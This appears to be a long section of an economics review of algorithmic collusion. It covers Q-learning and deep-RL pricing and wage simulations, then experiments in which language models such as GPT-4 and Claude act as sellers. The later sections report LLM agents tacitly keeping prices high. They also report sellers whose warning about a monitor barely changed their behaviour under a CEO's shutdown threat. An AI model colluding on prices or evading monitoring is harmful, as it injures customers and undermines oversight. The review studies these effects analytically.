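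Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022) examine a different limitation of Q-learning, which is that it updates only the estimate for the price the program charged. If two sellers both charge a high price and earn well, the estimate for that price rises, while the estimate for undercutting stays the same, even if it is outdated. They compared this with a program that also calculates, after every period, what each of the other prices would have earned. When undercutting would have earned more, this program lowers its price. In their simulations, prices then typically fell to the competitive level.

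The test is to give the program the profits it would have earned at other prices and see whether the high prices persist. The test can mislead if the program calculates those profits by assuming that the rival's price stays the same. It then ignores any later retaliation, so it may cut its price even when retaliation would make the cut unprofitable.

Programs can also go wrong by exploring in step. Douglas, Provost and Sundararajan (2026), in *The Illusion of Collusion*, study this with bandit algorithms, simple programs that track only the average profit of each action. Two sellers each choose a high or a low price. Each earns 0.8 if both choose high and 0.4 if both choose low. If they differ, the low-priced seller earns 1 and the other earns nothing. Neither program receives information about the other's price or profit.

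If the rival chooses high and low prices equally often and independently of the program, a high price earns 0.4 on average and a low price earns 0.7, so the program learns to charge the low price. But if two identical programs follow the same fixed routine for experimenting, both might try the high price in the first round and earn 0.8 each, then both try the low price in the second and earn 0.4 each. Each program's records then show the high price earning twice as much. Neither program records the 1 it would earn by undercutting, because whenever it tries the low price, its rival does too.

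Douglas and colleagues prove that identical programs without any randomness always end up at the high price in this game. Programs that keep experimenting at random at a constant rate never do in the long run, because their independent trials show that undercutting is profitable. Programs whose random experiments die out can end up at either price. If they experiment for a set time and then commit to the price that earned more on average, high prices become exponentially less likely the longer they experiment. If experimentation fades gradually instead, they tend to end up at the high price when the profit from both charging the low price is less than about a quarter of the profit from both charging the high one. In that case, early competition leads to high prices later, because both programs learn from it that the low price earns little.

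Two programs without randomness can settle on a high price even if they are not identical. When two such programs differed in how strongly they favored untested prices, 41 percent of 73,000 simulated games with randomly drawn payoffs still ended at the high price. Random demand seems to matter more than differences between the programs. In a richer market with a competitive price of 3, identical programs of this kind learned to charge the maximum of 10, but they charged less once the experimenters added random variation to demand, which real markets always have.

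Banchio and Mantegazza (2023) describe a related process, which they call spontaneous coupling, in programs that likewise don't use rivals' prices. Roughly, when one program undercuts, the other's profit collapses, so it soon switches to the low price as well. Both then earn little, their estimates for the low price fall, and they return to the high price at about the same time. The gain from undercutting is too brief to raise those estimates much. Each program reacts only to its own profit, though from outside the pattern can look like a price war followed by a truce.

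Researchers can distinguish these processes from punishment by hiding the rival's prices. A program that can't see a price cut can't respond to it directly, so if prices stay high anyway, something other than punishment is keeping them there. The evidence from Q-learning is mixed. Removing memory brought prices close to the competitive level in Calvano's market, but Bichler and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Lambin in which Q-learning without any memory of past prices still produced collusive outcomes. Researchers can also force one program to cut its price and observe how the other responds. Two bandit programs that have settled on a high price would not react promptly to a single cut, whereas Calvano's programs reacted in the next period.

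Customers pay the same high price in either case, but the remedies differ. Some economists have proposed forbidding pricing software from using competitors' prices. This would prevent programs from punishing a competitor's price cut, but it wouldn't affect programs that set high prices without using that data.

### Deep reinforcement learning

Calvano and colleagues expected more advanced programs to learn faster. These programs use deep reinforcement learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. When the program learns about one price, it also updates its estimates for similar prices. Studies since 2024 have tested several such methods, and the results differ greatly between them.

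*Exploring Competitive and Collusive Behaviors in Algorithmic Pricing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Schiffer and Bichler, 2025) compares ordinary Q-learning with two deep reinforcement learning methods. A deep Q-network (DQN) is Q-learning with a neural network, while proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the pricing rule directly, in small steps. The table gives the approximate collusion index for profits when both sellers used the same method.

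| Market | Q-learning | DQN | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calvano's market | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Identical products | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Identical products, limited capacity | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.34 |

Deng and colleagues attribute the difference to how the methods learn. Q-learning updates its table immediately after each period, so it can lock onto a run of high prices. DQN trains on random samples of past periods, a technique called experience replay, which breaks up such runs. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it separately.

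They also froze Q-learning programs that had trained against each other and had a new DQN or PPO program compete with them. The new program settled at a price of about 1.6, while the Q-learning program stayed near 1.8. The new program earned more than its share of the maximum joint profit, and the Q-learning program earned roughly the competitive profit. This is hard to reconcile with Calvano's finding that no opponent could gain much by exploiting a fully trained program. These Q-learning programs probably hadn't learned to punish a rival for undercutting them, or they would not have let it continue indefinitely.

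An older study, *By Fair Means or Foul* (Schlechtinger, Kosack and colleagues, 2024), reported high prices for both DQN and PPO, with three or five sellers, and even when each program saw only its own price. But the average price was above the level that maximizes joint profit. Sellers who were coordinating successfully would have no reason to go that high, so incomplete learning seems a more likely cause than coordination.

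The most recent study of learning speed, Frick's *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), uses soft actor-critic. In this method, one neural network estimates the value of each price, and another chooses prices with some deliberate randomness. In Calvano's market, these programs reached prices above the competitive level within about 50,000 periods instead of nearly a million.

The degree of collusion was much lower, however. The index averaged about 0.3 across 100 sessions, whereas two programs that picked prices at random from the allowed range would score 0.4. Frick repeated the test of forcing one program to cut its price, and the cut lost money in 36 percent of cases. When the cut was profitable, the gain was typically a few hundredths of a percent or less. The 36 percent is weaker evidence of punishment than it may seem, because the share had been 41 percent after 10,000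 periods, when prices were still near the competitive level. More convincing evidence is that after the unprofitable cuts, the rival matched the lower price and the two programs then raised their prices together in small steps.

Frick also tried PPO, and its index passed 0.8 within about 5,000 periods. These programs charged high prices whatever the rival did, so any rival could have undercut them. Deng and colleagues had found that PPO priced competitively in the same simulated market. It is therefore hard to predict prices from the method alone, because its settings and the way researchers set up the choice of prices can reverse the result.

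### Algorithms compared with people

People collude tacitly too, so high prices in a simulation don't by themselves show that software makes markets less competitive. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) put Q-learning programs and people in the same market. Two or three sellers offer an identical product to 60 simulated customers, who each buy one unit from the cheapest seller if the price is 4 or less. Sellers choose a whole-number price from 0 to 5. The competitive price is 1, and the collusive price is 4.

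With two sellers at a price of 4, each earns 120 per round. A seller that cuts its price to 3 takes the whole market and earns 180 once. If the price then falls to 1 permanently, each earns 30 per round, so by the reasoning used for the circle model, a δ of 0.4 is enough to sustain collusion. With three sellers, the required δ is about 0.63. In the experiment, δ was 0.95 for the programs. For people, the game continued after each round with a probability of 95 percent, which created the equivalent incentive.

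The programs learned by playing against one another. For the markets with both people and programs, Werner chose the program that best combined high profit with a strategy that was hard to exploit, and stopped it from learning further. The 313 participants knew which sellers were programs. Each program's profit went to another participant, so people had the same reasons to be generous or spiteful toward it as toward a human rival.

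With two sellers, markets run only by programs were always more collusive than markets with people. A market with one program and one person had about the same prices as a market with two people. With three sellers, a single program made the market more competitive than one with only people. Adding more programs could raise prices again, sometimes above the level in all-human markets, especially when the people were inexperienced.

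The most successful programs used win-stay lose-shift, a strategy well known from studies of the prisoner's dilemma. A program using it repeats its last choice if that turned out well and changes it otherwise. Two such programs can recover if one cuts its price by accident. The other loses customers and lowers its price too, both do badly, and both then return to the high price.

The comparison is limited because the people had much less practice than the programs. The three games lasted 25, 17 and 11 rounds, so each person set at most 53 prices, while the programs had trained for well over 100,000 periods.

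### From simulations to real markets

The most common objection is that learning takes too long. If prices change every hour, 850,000 periods last 97 years. The 50,000 periods in Frick's study would still take almost six years, and firms can't shorten the periods at will, because customers need time to react before a program can learn how much a price earns. The problem looks worse for wages, since an employer that reset them every week would need almost a thousand years to complete 50,000 periods.

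Calvano and colleagues reply that prices start to rise long before the programs finish learning. Firms could also train their software in a simulated market first, as developers do with programs that play chess or Go. But coordination, unlike skill at these games, depends on the particular partner. When the experimenters paired fully trained programs with new partners, the collusion index fell from 0.85 to about 0.2. It then recovered to somewhat below its old level in less than a tenth of the original learning time, which could still be years if firms set prices hourly. Bichler and colleagues report that Eschenbaum and coauthors (2022) also found that collusion broke down when programs moved from a training environment to a different market.

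In Werner's experiment, however, a program that had trained only against other programs kept prices about as high with an unfamiliar human partner as two people did with each other. A firm that picks software for being forgiving and hard to exploit may therefore lose less when it moves the software to a live market than randomly paired programs do.

Most simulations also assume identical programs. Grondin, Charpentier and Ratz (2025), in *Beyond Human Intervention*, point out that this requires both firms to choose the same learning rate and pace of exploration, as well as the same kind of software. When these settings differed, they found it difficult to get every firm earning more than the competitive profit. Deng and colleagues saw something similar with Q-learning, where the faster learner tended to set lower prices and earn more at the other's expense.

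Grondin and colleagues propose a program that gets around this by pursuing two objectives at once. It learns to profit from regularities in its rivals' pricing and to model their behavior. With this change, they again obtained high prices, more reliably than before. This is at best a partial reply, because it requires someone to design software to steer competitors, while the original worry was about ordinary programs not designed for that purpose. However, firms that buy from the same vendor may end up with identical programs without trying.

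Differences between the firms matter less in the simulations. When Calvano and colleagues cut one firm's production cost to a quarter of the other's, the index fell from 0.85 to 0.71. Random swings in demand lowered it to between 0.70 and 0.80. A competitor that kept entering and leaving the market lowered it further, to below 0.6. Punishments also became mild, and many price cuts became profitable.

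Adding sellers lowered the index in Calvano's market, to 0.64 with three and 0.56 with four. Part of the decline came from the larger table, which has more than 750,000 cells with four sellers, so the programs visit each cell less often. With more exploration, the index for three sellers rose to almost 0.75. Frick's faster programs scored about 0.25 with three sellers, and with four they needed around 100,000 periods before punishment made a sizable share of price cuts unprofitable. None of these studies includes more than five sellers, so they offer no direct evidence about markets with dozens of competitors.

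## Simulations of algorithms that learn to set wages

Very few researchers have simulated programs that learn to set wages. The main experiment is by Dawid and colleagues, who designed the circle of 104 workers discussed earlier. TechXplore's *When the algorithm determines wages* (2026) describes simulations from universities in Darmstadt, Bielefeld and Côte d'Azur in which programs learned to pay very little where only a few firms competed. Dawid and colleagues work at the Darmstadt and Bielefeld universities, so this is probably a later version of their study rather than an independent check. *Who Benefits from Salary Prediction Tools?*, by Kamp, Creel and Fazelpour, presents the only other closely related simulation, which simulates pay negotiations instead of posted wages.

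### The programs and the two platforms

Dawid and colleagues set their experiment on online labor platforms, where employers post tasks for remote workers. Pay there is often low, sometimes below the legal minimum, and on Amazon Mechanical Turk about 10 percent of employers post roughly 98 percent of the tasks. But low pay on these platforms doesn't require collusion. Some estimates put the elasticity of labor supply to an employer as low as 0.1. By the formula in the first section, an employer acting alone at that elasticity would pay about 9 percent of the value a worker adds.

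The experiment compares take-it-or-leave-it platforms such as Mechanical Turk with bidding platforms such as Upwork, but no worker bids in the simulation. On both platforms, the firms name wages and the workers choose between them. The only difference is that each firm's program receives both firms' last wages on the take-it-or-leave-it platform but only its own firm's last wage on the bidding platform. The comparison therefore tests whether it matters that employers can see each other's pay.

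Each firm uses a tiny deep Q-network (DQN), with fewer than 100 nodes. The neural network takes in the last wage or wages and estimates the long-run payoff of each of 28 possible wages, from 2 to 23.6 in steps of 0.8. These include the competitive wage of 19.6 and the collusive wage of 5.2.

At first, the programs pay only random wages. The chance of a random wage falls to 50 percent after about 11,600 periods, 5 percent after 50,000 and 0.25 percent after 100,000. Dawid and colleagues did 100 runs of 500,000 periods for each setting.

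### What the programs learned to pay

The wages depended almost entirely on experience replay, the feature of a DQN that lets it train on a random sample of past observations.

| Platform | Replay | Wage in most runs | Periods needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-it-or-leave-it | On | Close to 19.6 | About 200,000 |
| Bidding | On | Close to 19.6 | About 350,000 |
| Take-it-or-leave-it | Off | Close to 5.2 | About 100,000 |
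| Bidding | Off | Close to 5.2 | About 100,000 |

With replay, the collusion index was close to 0, and workers received about two-thirds of the 30 they added to revenue. Without replay, the index was close to 1 in most runs, and workers received about a sixth. Wages ended well below the competitive level in every run without replay, although in a few they stopped partway between the two benchmarks.

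A low average wage early in a run is weak evidence of coordination, because the programs may not have learned anything yet. Two programs that picked wages at random would pay 12.8 on average, which gives an index of 0.47.

Dawid and colleagues also tested the programs in a market where workers' tastes were so strong that the two firms didn't compete. Programs with and without replay both found the most profitable wage. A program without replay can therefore solve a simple wage-setting problem, and its difficulties seem to come from learning alongside a rival.

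### How experience replay works

After each period, a program records the situation it was in, the wage it paid, the profit it earned and the situation that followed. With replay, it keeps the last 100,000 records and draws 32 at random every period. It then adjusts the network to fit all 32, much as the Q-learning update adjusts a single cell. Once the memory is full, the program uses each record about 32 times on average before deleting it. Without replay, it trains once on the latest record and then discards it.

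Suppose both firms are paying 5.2 and one program tries 12.4, which raises its profit for that period. Without replay, the program trains its network on this result only once, and a long series of periods at 5.2 may follow. Because the same network holds the estimates for all wages, training on 5.2 can also shift the estimate for 12.4 and erase what the program had learned.

With replay, the algorithm keeps resampling the successful raise, along with records from the early phase, when both firms paid random wages. Those early records are especially useful because the two firms' wages were unrelated, so they show what a firm earns by paying a higher wage against many different rival wages.

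This account is plausible, but Dawid and colleagues show only that replay matters, not why. Switching off replay both removes the program's old records and cuts its training from 32 records per period to one. The reduced training probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since wages stayed below the competitive level even with a learning rate ten times higher, which makes each record count for more.

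The length of the memory seems to matter less than one might expect. When Dawid and colleagues kept replay on but cut the memory from 100,000 records to as few as 100, wages never came close to 5.2. A DQN estimates future profit with a frozen copy of its network, which it replaces from time to time, and whether wages reached the competitive level depended on how often it did so. With a short memory, wages were still competitive if the DQN replaced the copy frequently, but they fell below the competitive level if it did so only every 10,000 periods.

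Outdated estimates of future profit may therefore also lower pay. The programs without replay also used the slow schedule of 10,000 periods, and Dawid and colleagues report no runs in which these programs used a faster one. They, too, might pay more if they replaced the frozen copy more often.

Replay doesn't guarantee competition in every market, since the DQN sellers simulated by Deng and colleagues still charged somewhat high prices for identical products.

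### Were the programs punishing each other?

Without replay, wages fell to about 5.2 even on the bidding platform, where neither program could observe its rival's wage increases. Each program there bases its next wage only on its own last wage, so once it has stopped learning, it does the same thing whether its rival pays 5.2 or 12.4. The rival could switch to 12.4 and earn an extra 259.2 every period without setting off a wage war. Neither program learned to do this, so the low wages fit incomplete learning better than a threat of punishment.

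The programs never stop learning entirely, though. If one firm raised its wage to 12.4, the other's profit would drop from 1,289.6 to 396.8. Training on this result would lower the second program's estimate for a wage of 5.2, and it might then change its wage. A program could therefore respond to a raise even if it has no data on the other firm's wage. The process would resemble the spontaneous coupling described in the previous section. Programs without replay would probably react fastest, since they train only on the latest result.

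Too little experimentation is a weaker explanation for the collusion. In one test, Dawid and colleagues made experimentation fade ten times more slowly, so each program made almost 160,000 random choices instead of about 17,000. The programs without replay still colluded. They had tried higher wages many times, so they more likely failed to retain what they earned at those wages.

On the take-it-or-leave-it platform, the programs had the information they needed to punish a raise. The similar results on the two platforms suggest that the same process produced them, but two different processes could also have led to the same wage.

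Tests that researchers have used on pricing programs could settle this, but Dawid and colleagues don't report any. They could force one program to raise its wage for a single period, or check whether the two programs are playing best responses to each other. If they set the discount factor to zero and wages still fell to 5.2, fear of punishment could not be the reason. The paper doesn't give the discount factor the programs used, so readers can't compare it with the minimum of 0.26 that collusion requires in this market. The code is public, in ETACE's *AI_Labormarket*, so other researchers could run these tests.

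The similar wages on the two simulated platforms may not be a general result, because what algorithms can observe may matter more in other markets. Possnig (2026), in *Monitoring, Market Primitives, and the Stability of Algorithmic Collusion*, works out when advanced algorithms learn competitive prices and finds that this depends on how the information they receive interacts with market conditions.

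The cause of the low wage affects how long it would last. If the cause is incomplete learning, a firm that switched to better software could pay 12.4 and win most of the workers. The other firm would then earn less than under ordinary competition, so it would have good reason to replace its software too. If punishment sustained the low wage instead, the first firm would gain little by switching.

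Better software doesn't always restore competition, however. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) shows how prices can rise without threats, which many economists regard as a requirement for collusion. In its model, one seller's algorithm has "no swap regret", which roughly means that the seller could not have earned more by replacing every use of one price with some other price. Many natural responses by a second seller still lead to prices above the competitive level. Nobody seems to have worked out the equivalent result for wages.

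### More employers and less uniform markets

When the algorithms learned without replay, collusion disappeared as Dawid and colleagues added employers. With four or five employers, wages came close to the competitive level on both platforms. When the algorithms learned with replay, wages were close to that level for any number of employers from two to five.

In theory, four employers on the circle could sustain the collusive wage if they were patient enough (a discount factor of at least 0.65), so theory alone does not explain why collusion broke down. In Calvano's pricing market, part of the decline came from larger tables, which the programs had more trouble filling in. That can't be the reason on the bidding platform, because each program there receives only its own last wage, however many rivals it has.

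The reason may be that a firm with three rivals gains far more workers by raising pay than a firm with one rival does. The gain is so large that even a program that forgets quickly might detect it. This is a guess, since Dawid and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

The result makes the experiment less alarming for large platforms, because a tenth of the employers on Mechanical Turk is presumably far more than four firms. The danger would be greater for specialized tasks that only two or three employers post, or for ordinary jobs in a small town.

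Differences between the two firms did not prevent collusion. In the most uneven version, a worker added 24 at one firm and 36 at the other. The competitive wages were 17.6 and 21.6, and the collusive wages were 2.2 and 8.2. To maximize their joint profit, the firms would have had to pay different wages, and the less productive one would have employed only 22 workers. Programs without replay still colluded, while programs with replay paid competitive wages.

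Random changes in productivity of up to 20 percent made no difference to the pattern either. This is somewhat surprising, because random demand weakened collusion in several of the pricing studies. The main result also held with different strengths of workers' tastes and different numbers of layers in the network.

These tests vary the market or the settings, but both firms always use the same kind of program. Dawid and colleagues did not pair a program that uses replay with one that doesn't, although real competitors might easily differ in this way. They also did not run ordinary Q-learning in the wage market. Like a DQN without replay, it learns only from the latest observation, but it keeps a separate estimate for every wage, so updating one doesn't change the others.

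### Learning on a real platform

The programs without replay needed about 100,000 periods to reach the collusive wage. That would take 274 years if an employer changed its wage once a day, about 11 years at one change an hour, and about 69 days at one a minute.

A firm could conceivably change its wage once a minute on a platform for tasks that last a few minutes. But in the simulation, all 104 workers reconsider their choice in every period, so the firm immediately learns how profitable its wage is. A real employer might attract two or three workers in a minute, or none, and would need much longer to tell a good wage from a bad one. It would also have to pay random wages more than half the time for the first eight days, which few hospitals or warehouses could do.

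Employers could avoid the wait by training their programs in a simulated market before using them. *Robust Algorithmic Collusion* (2022) gives some reason to doubt that collusion would survive the move to a real market. In its pricing simulations, programs that trained together charged high prices, but collusion vanished when they faced other programs and didn't return with further training. The programs had adapted too closely to the rival they had trained with. This is less worrying than the result of Calvano and colleagues, whose programs recovered most of their high prices after a period of learning with a new partner.

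The same study found that collusion could survive if designers limited the strategies the programs could learn. The bidding platform imposes such a limit, because a program that doesn't receive its rival's wage can't base a strategy on it. Two programs that had separately learned to pay 5.2 would probably keep paying it when matched with each other. That would not be true of programs that rely on a complex pattern of punishment that only their old partner would recognize. The study concludes that coordination between firms on the design of their algorithms deserves attention. Such coordination could become an issue when competing employers buy software from the same company.

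An employer would also have to choose a program without replay. Developers normally use replay with a DQN because it improves learning, so an employer that installed a standard DQN would get the version that paid competitive wages. Dawid and colleagues conclude that authorities should examine such features of wage-setting software rather than ban it outright.

Profit could still lead employers to choose the version without replay. If an employer tested each version against a copy of that version, it would earn 540.8 per period with replay and 1,289.6 without, so the test would favor switching replay off. That choice would probably backfire if the actual rival used replay, because the rival could learn to pay more and take most of the workers. Both firms would do well only if both switched replay off, so coordinating on a wage would partly require coordinating on software.

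### When workers learn too

Workers on the circle follow a fixed rule and always know what both firms pay. Kamp and colleagues instead simulate a market in which workers and firms both use Q-learning and neither side knows the going rate. They wanted to find out whether salary prediction tools, such as the one on the job site Glassdoor, help workers negotiate.

The market has 100 workers and five firms. Each worker adds 1 to revenue, wages are multiples of 0.2, and jobs differ only in pay. In every period, a firm first picks a salary benchmark, either its own payroll data or a shared benchmark that pools data from all contributing firms. It then chooses the 10th, 50th or 90th percentile of that benchmark as the most it will pay. Workers don't see this limit. They choose a firm to approach and either name a wage or stay silent. If the wage is within the limit, the worker gets it. If it is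 above the limit, the worker loses their job with a probability of 25 or 50 percent.

Kamp and colleagues compared markets in which workers knew only their own wage, saw salary ranges that firms posted, saw ranges from a prediction tool, or saw both kinds of range. The tool based its estimates on wages that workers had chosen to share. They ran each version 120 times, for 20,000 periods per run.

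When workers knew only their own wage, average pay was mostly around 0.2 in the riskier market and 0.4 in the safer one. Every other arrangement raised it substantially. In the main experiment, pay in the riskier market was highest when workers had both sources, but in the safer market having both was not significantly better than having either one alone.

The tool led workers to name a wage in 70 to 85 percent of periods, compared with 5 to 28 percent without it. But posted ranges alone also raised pay, even though workers who saw only the ranges rarely asked for more. Knowing which firms might agree probably helped workers as much as asking often.

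Workers benefited unevenly when some explored less than others, a difference Kamp and colleagues use to represent obstacles such as a smaller job-search area. In four of the six versions they tested, the gap between the two groups was significantly smaller with posted ranges alone than with the tool alone. The tool disproportionately benefited workers who explored more and had started with higher wages.

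The pay of 0.2 is not evidence of collusion among the firms. In this model, a firm gains 1 minus the wage for each offer it accepts and loses 1 for each offer it rejects, and its reward is the average of these amounts over all the offers it received. Turning down an expensive worker therefore never brings an immediate gain, and attracting more applicants doesn't help either, because the reward is an average. The firms thus lack the usual reason to compete for workers, and pay may be low mainly because workers are afraid to ask for more and firms base their limits on existing wages.

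The shared benchmark is the part of the model most relevant to collusion, because it lets firms set pay using their rivals' data. But it was available in all four arrangements, and firms received a small bonus for using it. Kamp and colleagues therefore can't say whether pooling data lowered wages. To find out, they would need to run the same market without the benchmark.

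## Experiments with language models as price setters

Programs that learn by trial and error need thousands of periods before they set sensible prices or wages, and few employers could wait that long. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, come already trained on enormous amounts of text, so a firm can ask one for a price on the first day. In most experiments on collusion between language models, the models act as sellers, not employers.

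### How a language model sets a price

In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for both sellers in the market that Calvano and colleagues used for Q-learning. In that market, the competitive price is about 1.47 and the price that maximizes joint profit is about 1.93.

Each seller's software sends GPT-4 a plain-English prompt in every period. The prompt states the goal, the cost of a unit and a price above which nobody would buy. It also lists both sellers' prices for up to 100 past periods, along with the seller's own sales and profits. It omits how demand depends on price and the fact that the competitor is also a computer.

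GPT-4 keeps no memory from one prompt to the next, so the software also supplies two files of notes from the previous period, one with plans for prices to try and the other with insights about the market. GPT-4 writes out its reasoning, rewrites both files and chooses a price. When GPT-4 was the only seller in a market, it found the most profitable price in all 12 runs with the notes, but in only 6 of 12 when the experimenters erased them after every period.

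The two sellers can't exchange messages, and the prompt doesn't suggest cooperating or retaliating. A run lasts 300 periods, whereas Calvano's programs took 850,000 on average to settle.

### How much the wording matters

Fish and colleagues compared two prompts that both asked for the highest long-run profit and differed by only a few lines. The "profit prompt" included the instruction "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The "sales prompt" encouraged riskier experiments and included the statement that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". They ran the market 21 times with each prompt.

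Prices ended above the competitive level with both prompts. With the sales prompt, they averaged 1.69 over the last 50 periods, and the collusion index for profits was about 0.55. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes even above 1.93, and joint profit came close to the maximum. The remark about sales gave GPT-4 no new information. When the experimenters asked whether a lower price usually sells more, GPT-4 answered yes every time with either prompt, so the difference in prices probably came from emphasis.

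The result also held with a much stronger model than GPT-4. In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with the profit prompt and GPT-5.2. Prices averaged 1.79, with a profit index of about 0.43.

Instructions about patience had mixed effects. Telling GPT-4 that early profit is always preferable to later profit left its prices at 1.69. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025) instead put a numerical discount factor in the prompt for a version of DeepSeek-R1, a freely downloadable model. Two sellers with a discount factor of 0.95 charged 1.80 on average, while two with a factor of 0 charged the competitive price.

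These findings are compatible. By the reasoning used for the circle model, a seller in this market prefers a shared price of 1.80 over undercutting if δ is above about 0.26. So a mild preference for early profit shouldn't change the outcome, but ignoring the future altogether should.

A firm could also tell its software not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues tried this with two patient sellers running GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, prices fell to about 1.04. That is just above the production cost of 1 and far below what competing sellers would charge, so a real firm would probably delete the instruction. *Institutional AI* (2026) tested a ban on collusion in a market where firms choose quantities of two products and can collude by each giving up one product. According to *Who Leads and Who Collects*, the ban did not reduce collusion there, but outside enforcement did.

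### Are the sellers avoiding price wars?

Researchers can read the model's notes for evidence of its motives, which a Q-learning table doesn't provide. In the main experiment, GPT-4 wrote about 88,000 sentences of plans. Only 239 mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were about avoiding one.

A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, so Fish and colleagues tested whether the notes affect prices. They rewound each run to an early period, replaced a seller's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars, erased its insights and let GPT-4 choose again. Across 3,024 trials, prices rose by 0.039 on average. When they inserted sentences about undercutting instead, prices fell by 0.038. They erased the insights in both cases, so the difference must come from the content of the inserted sentences.

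Concern about price wars is thus one cause of the high prices, but it may not be the main one. Even the sales prompt raised prices 0.22 above the competitive level, and the effect of a single sentence is small by comparison. That effect could build up over a run, however.

It is less clear that a price cut would start a price war. With the profit prompt, a seller lowered its price by only about 0.01 after its rival cut its price by 0.10. Because prices adjusted gradually, the response would eventually reach about 0.02 if the rival kept its price down. Calvano's programs lowered their price by 0.24 after a forced cut.

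If both sellers charge 1.80 and one permanently cuts its price to 1.61, a response this weak would leave that seller earning about 6 percent more than before. The estimate comes from ordinary price movements, so a large cut might provoke a stronger reaction. But when Fish and colleagues gave one seller the profit prompt and the other the sales prompt, the seller with the sales prompt charged less and earned more.

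*Who Leads and Who Collects* found similar passivity in newer models. After the first 30 periods, sellers using Google's Gemini or Anthropic's Claude cut their own prices in response to a new undercut only about one time in five. Their prices seem to have stayed high largely because the sellers had stopped adjusting them. A competitor could profit from this, as it could with poorly trained Q-learning programs.

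### When the sellers differ

Most of these experiments give every seller the same model and instructions, which real competitors may not have. In the tests by Keppo and colleagues, pairing a patient seller with one that ignored the future lowered the average price from 1.80 to 1.62. Pairing a larger version of DeepSeek-R1 with a smaller one hardly changed the price, although prices took more than twice as long to settle. When a language model competed with a Q-learning program, prices did not settle within 1,000 periods, and the lower price ended between 1.51 and 1.58.

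Keppo and colleagues conclude that collusion is fragile when firms differ, but in their experiments with GPT-5-mini, a difference in patience brought the market closer to full collusion, even though it lowered the average price. Two patient sellers charged 2.31, which is so far above 1.93 that they lost many customers and scored only about 0.15 on the profit index. When only one seller was patient, the average price was 2.00, which would give an index of about 0.96 if both sellers charged it.

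*Who Leads and Who Collects* mixed different companies' models, using the cheapest version each company offered. Four sellers competed for 200 periods in a market with a competitive price of 1.33 and a collusive price of 2.05. The table shows the average profit index over 20 runs.

| Models used by the four sellers | Collusion index for profits |
|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 |
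| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 |
| One of each | 0.02 |

GPT's score was negative because its high prices, which averaged 2.62, drove customers away and left the sellers earning little, not because the sellers were competing. Given how many comparisons the study makes, most of the differences between mixed markets and the corresponding single-model markets could be due to chance. The clearest exception is the market with one of each model, which was less collusive than the average single-model market.

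The results seem to depend heavily on starting prices. Every Gemini seller opened at 3.00 and every Claude seller at 2.50. Prices then fell for up to 30 periods and mostly stopped falling after that, often while still well above the competitive price, but in four of the 20 all-Gemini markets they stayed at 3.00. In markets with two Gemini and two DeepSeek sellers, Gemini kept prices high, but DeepSeek charged about 0.06 less and earned more.

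Firms may have reason to buy language models even if prices don't rise. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had a language model compete with four standard learning programs. Over 2,000 periods, it earned 71 to 72 percent of the joint profit, mainly by undercutting rivals that were still experimenting. The advantage disappeared against programs that could calculate what every other price would have earned. One of these earned 71 percent of the joint profit against a language model that used Fish and colleagues' setup.

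### More than two sellers

Keppo and colleagues also increased the number of patient DeepSeek sellers. They report prices 36 percent above the competitive level with three sellers, 11 percent with four and 3 percent with five. But they calculated all three figures from the competitive price for two sellers, 1.47, and the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The table instead compares each market's price with the competitive price for that number of sellers.

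| Sellers | Price charged | Competitive price | Excess over competitive price | Collusion index for prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 22% | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 46% | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 23% | 0.42 |
| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 15% | 0.26 |

Collusion still weakens with four and five sellers, but less than the original percentages suggest. The five sellers' prices hadn't settled after 1,000 periods, and 1.51 was the lowest price any of them charged at the end, so their average price was higher.

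Three sellers reached a price of 2.00, exactly the price that maximizes joint profit. This may be partly luck, since 2.00 is also a round number they could settle on without calculating anything. Collusion among four sellers is not always difficult, as the scores for Claude and Gemini show.

### What sellers can see and say

Rivals' prices seem to be the most important information in the prompt. When Keppo and colleagues hid the rival's prices from one of two patient sellers, the average price fell from 1.80 to 1.58. Bichler and colleagues started with Fish and colleagues' setup and changed one feature at a time. Prices stayed high when the model had to choose from a fixed list or state a probability for each price. They fell most when the experimenters hid the rival's prices or replaced the period-by-period record with a summary.

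The model wrote about its competitor in at least 96 percent of its notes when it was given full records and rival prices, compared with 3 to 6 percent when it was given only summaries and no rival prices. In the wage simulation by Dawid and colleagues, by contrast, hiding the rival's wage made little difference. Pay secrecy might therefore do more to prevent collusion between language models than between simple learning programs.

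In *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions*, Agrawal, Teo and colleagues (2025) let sellers talk to each other. In a double auction, buyers post bids while sellers post asking prices, and a trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an asking price. Each of the five buyers valued one lot of metal at $100, and each of the five sellers valued one at $80. The trade price was halfway between the bid and the asking price.

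When the sellers, all running GPT-4.1, could send each other messages, they asked for higher and more similar prices. But the difference in average trade price ($90.52 with messages, $87.71 without) could be due to chance, and the sellers' total profit was no higher.

Agrawal and colleagues then warned the sellers that a monitor was reading their messages and that they would lose their licenses if they colluded. The average price fell to $86.24. In another version, the sellers got a message from the CEO threatening to shut down those with poor profit margins, and the price rose to $96.26. With both the warning and the threat, the average was $96.16, so the warning had almost no effect on sellers under pressure.

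However, these prices are weak evidence of collusion. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price, but with five buyers and five sellers trading one lot each, any price between $80 and $100 would balance supply and demand. The CEO also wrote that management was tracking each seller's average price, which would give even a seller acting alone a reason to hold out for a higher price.

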